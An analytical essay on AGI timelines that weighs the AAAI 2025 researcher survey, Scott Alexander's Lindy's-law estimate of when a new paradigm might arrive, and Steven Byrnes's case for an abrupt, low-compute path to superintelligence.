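Since Chollet's statement, GPT-6 Astra with its memory features has matched human efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, and a new idea may have helped. The planning architecture that LeCun offers as an alternative is a new design rather than a new principle.

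Amodei and Hassabis may also disagree less than they seem to. Hassabis says that about half of his company's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, and he expects AGI to need both. Companies that continue on the "present course" innovate too. A thought experiment on Cook's site illustrates this. Around the release of GPT-4, some researchers already felt that something more was needed, and reasoning models and tool use followed. If everyone had decided then that nothing more was needed, the field might not have developed either one.

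Amodei and Altman run companies whose value depends on the current approach, so their confidence is weak evidence on its own. A survey can at least show whether people with less at stake agree.

### What the AAAI survey asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research, together with a survey of its community. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 67% were mainly affiliated with a university and 19% with a corporate research group. About a fifth were students.

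The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, although the question covered all current approaches. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Brodsky reports that most respondents believe deep learning alone isn't enough. That is a much stronger claim, because someone who expected AGI from an ordinary transformer with one new training stage could have answered "unlikely" without doubting deep learning.

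Answers to the question therefore don't show whether a respondent expects a new design or a new principle, or how long they think the missing piece would take to find. Someone could doubt scaling and still expect AGI within five years.

The number of people the 76% represents is also uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world. If as many people answered the AGI questions as the reasoning questions, the 76% would represent about 200 people.

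Some respondents seem to think symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, are missing. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought these techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, though it is hard to say what half would mean in practice. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, gives Brodsky an example in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic component checks that it makes logical sense. The refinement programs for ARC's grid puzzles already do something similar, so a new design may already provide part of what these respondents wanted.

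The survey is also at least 18 months old, and reasoning models were new when people answered it. It is reasonable evidence that academic researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but not that they still do.

### How long a missing idea might take

Scott Alexander argues that if skeptics are right that language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed, how far off AGI is depends on how new that paradigm has to be. Many people conclude from the same premise that AGI must be far off.

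He lists the main steps toward today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with more than one layer) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. He treats these steps as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. The missing idea would then be about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

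To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about that much longer. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait nine more years for an equally important advance, and 16 years for one as important as deep learning. He also gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within five.

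Alexander doesn't give the formula, but his figures follow from a short calculation. Let s be the years since the last advance and T the years between that advance and the next. If today is a random moment between the two advances, the fraction of T already past, s/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

1. The wait will be longer than t years if T is greater than s + t.
2. That is the same as saying that s/T is less than s/(s + t).
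3. Because all fractions are equally likely, the chance of this is s/(s + t).

The chance that the advance comes within t years is therefore t/(s + t). It reaches 50% when t = s and 25% when t = s/3. Applying this to other items on his list gives very different answers:

| The missing idea is as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
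| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another transformer-sized idea should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving in the next three years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI. This follows from the rule, but the same rule gives a 25% chance that nobody finds the idea before 2053. The argument is therefore a poor reason to be sure that AGI is near, though it is a good reply to anyone who is sure that it is far away.

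### Testing the estimate

The estimated wait in the table depends heavily on which past advance is used for comparison. If AGI needs only another new design, the natural comparisons are chain of thought and the transformer. If it needs a new principle, the list has no recent precedent, and one would have to go back at least to 1967. Alexander would reject the 1967 row because he expects AGI to use deep learning, but he justifies this only briefly, saying that deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer. Anyone who disagrees can apply Alexander's method to that row and get a median wait of 59 years.

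Each row also rests on a single interval that hasn't ended yet. The finished intervals on the list range from two years to 43. Someone who had applied the rule in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected the next advance around 1985, but it came in 2010. The rule would have given a wait that long a 21% chance, so it wasn't wrong, but it rules out very little.

The exact form of the rule makes little difference to the near-term forecast. If transformer-sized advances arrived at random, at a steady average of one every nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Alexander's 25%. The longer-term forecast would change much more, with the chance reaching 75% within about 12 years instead of 27.

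A more serious problem is that the next big advance may not be the one AGI needs. Hassabis speaks of one or two innovations. If AGI needed two transformer-sized ideas, one after the other, it would take nearly nine years to reach a 25% chance of having both under the steady-rate version. It would take about six if researchers could look for both at the same time. Alexander's figure of three years is for one missing idea and no false starts.

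He considers whether the easy discoveries are already gone. He answers that fields attract more researchers as they mature, which roughly offsets the growing difficulty, and that AI has grown faster than almost any field before it. He also expects AI systems to speed up the search, so he treats the estimate from Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait.

This is plausible, but it fits badly with his claim that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that claim is right, much of the growth in researchers has gone into improving language models, and the number of people looking for an alternative may have grown far less. Help from AI systems is uncertain too. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up promising ideas too early, which would be a weakness in a search for a new paradigm.

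### Would progress resume where it stopped?

A new idea takes time to find, and then more time to make work at scale. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks most of those years went into scaling up, and companies have already built the data centers. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try out proposals they already have. He then expects progress to continue from where language models stopped, at the same rate.

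If the needed ideas have already been proposed, nobody has to wait nine years for a discovery. This is a second argument, and it doesn't depend on Lindy's law. The history of reasoning models supports it fairly well. Williams's rule had been available since 1992, and DeepSeek could apply a version of it to a finished base model, so none of the compute used to train that model was wasted.

A method that can't build on existing models would be harder to get started. LeCun's planning architecture took about four years to go from a proposal to a demonstration with a simulated robot in a maze. Such a method could use the same data centers, but it would need its own training data and years of the kind of tuning transformers have had. It might also be poorly suited to the chips, as the LSTM was.

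The weakest part of Alexander's argument is the claim that progress would continue at the same rate. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's did, so changing the architecture changed the rate. The loss of a successor to the transformer could likewise fall faster or slower, and Alexander gives no reason to expect the same rate.

### An abrupt change on modest hardware

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, expects much more sudden progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks a different kind of learning algorithm will reach it with "shockingly little compute".

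His main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The genome is too small to hold a complicated design, and human brains have changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with brains of the same design invented farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that there is an important and fairly simple algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

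His estimates are far outside the usual range:

- **Arrival:** probably 5 to 25 years from 2025, with a good deal of doubt at both ends.
- **Training compute:** about one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed. That would be roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOPs.
- **Further research:** 0 to 30 person-years between the first clearly impressive results and superintelligence.
- **Time for that step:** two years at most, and possibly almost none.

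The last two follow from a contrast with language models. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early, but Byrnes thinks imitation alone can't go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go without studying human games. It would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would have solved nearly all the hard problems and would need little more to reach superintelligence.

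He illustrates the difference with Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. He says a language model trained on text without grammar would not produce grammar. A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* cites a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel as a counterexample. Networks that started from scratch in a shared environment developed a few symbols with interpretable meanings, but these fall well short of a language with nested sentences.

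In the longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter argues that engineers would combine weaker versions of the new method with language models and run them on large clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one graphics card. The commenter points out that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and estimates that AlphaZero's method needed some 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled play to strongly superhuman play.

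Byrnes answers that a gradual path needs a bottleneck that keeps a system short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work, while still letting it do impressive new things. He can't think of such a bottleneck. He also expects that mixing in imitation would produce nothing better than a language model.

The commenter expects the slow step to be making an inefficient early version as efficient as the brain. The history of deep learning makes this believable. The core of a modern language model can be explained in about 30 pages, as the commenter notes, but it took many years of research to develop, so an algorithm with a short description can still be hard to find or get working. In Byrnes's favor, a weak early version may have no use. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI worker that learns on the job but 100 times more slowly than a person. If a person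 needs 5 to 10 demonstrations of a task, this worker would need 500 to 1,000, and few employers would use it. A method could improve for years at that stage without attracting much attention.

The compute estimate is the most speculative of the four. It rests on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes, and in another comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, a reader estimates a human lifetime of computation at about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, 15 times Byrnes's figure. Training with that much compute cost only about $200,000 in 2025, so many groups could afford it even if the higher figure is right. The reader still thinks that cheap compute alone justifies at most a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Another reader sees no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if language models stall, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm.

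### What Alexander and Byrnes both assume

Both treat the brain as proof that a network can learn this way, and both assume that the missing piece is compact enough for a few people to find. If human intelligence depends on 20 separate tricks, each useless without most of the others, both estimates are too short. They also agree that hardware is no longer the obstacle, and that safety work should not wait for the missing idea. Byrnes would want that work to begin now even if AGI were 25 years away.

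Alexander's rule, counted from the transformer, gives a 36% chance of a new paradigm within five years, while Byrnes is skeptical that one will arrive that soon. They disagree more about how well the trend in language models predicts future progress. Alexander thinks it is the best guide, even if something else eventually replaces those models. If Byrnes is right, the trend is almost useless for predicting when the change will come, because the new method will look unimportant until shortly before it overtakes everything else.
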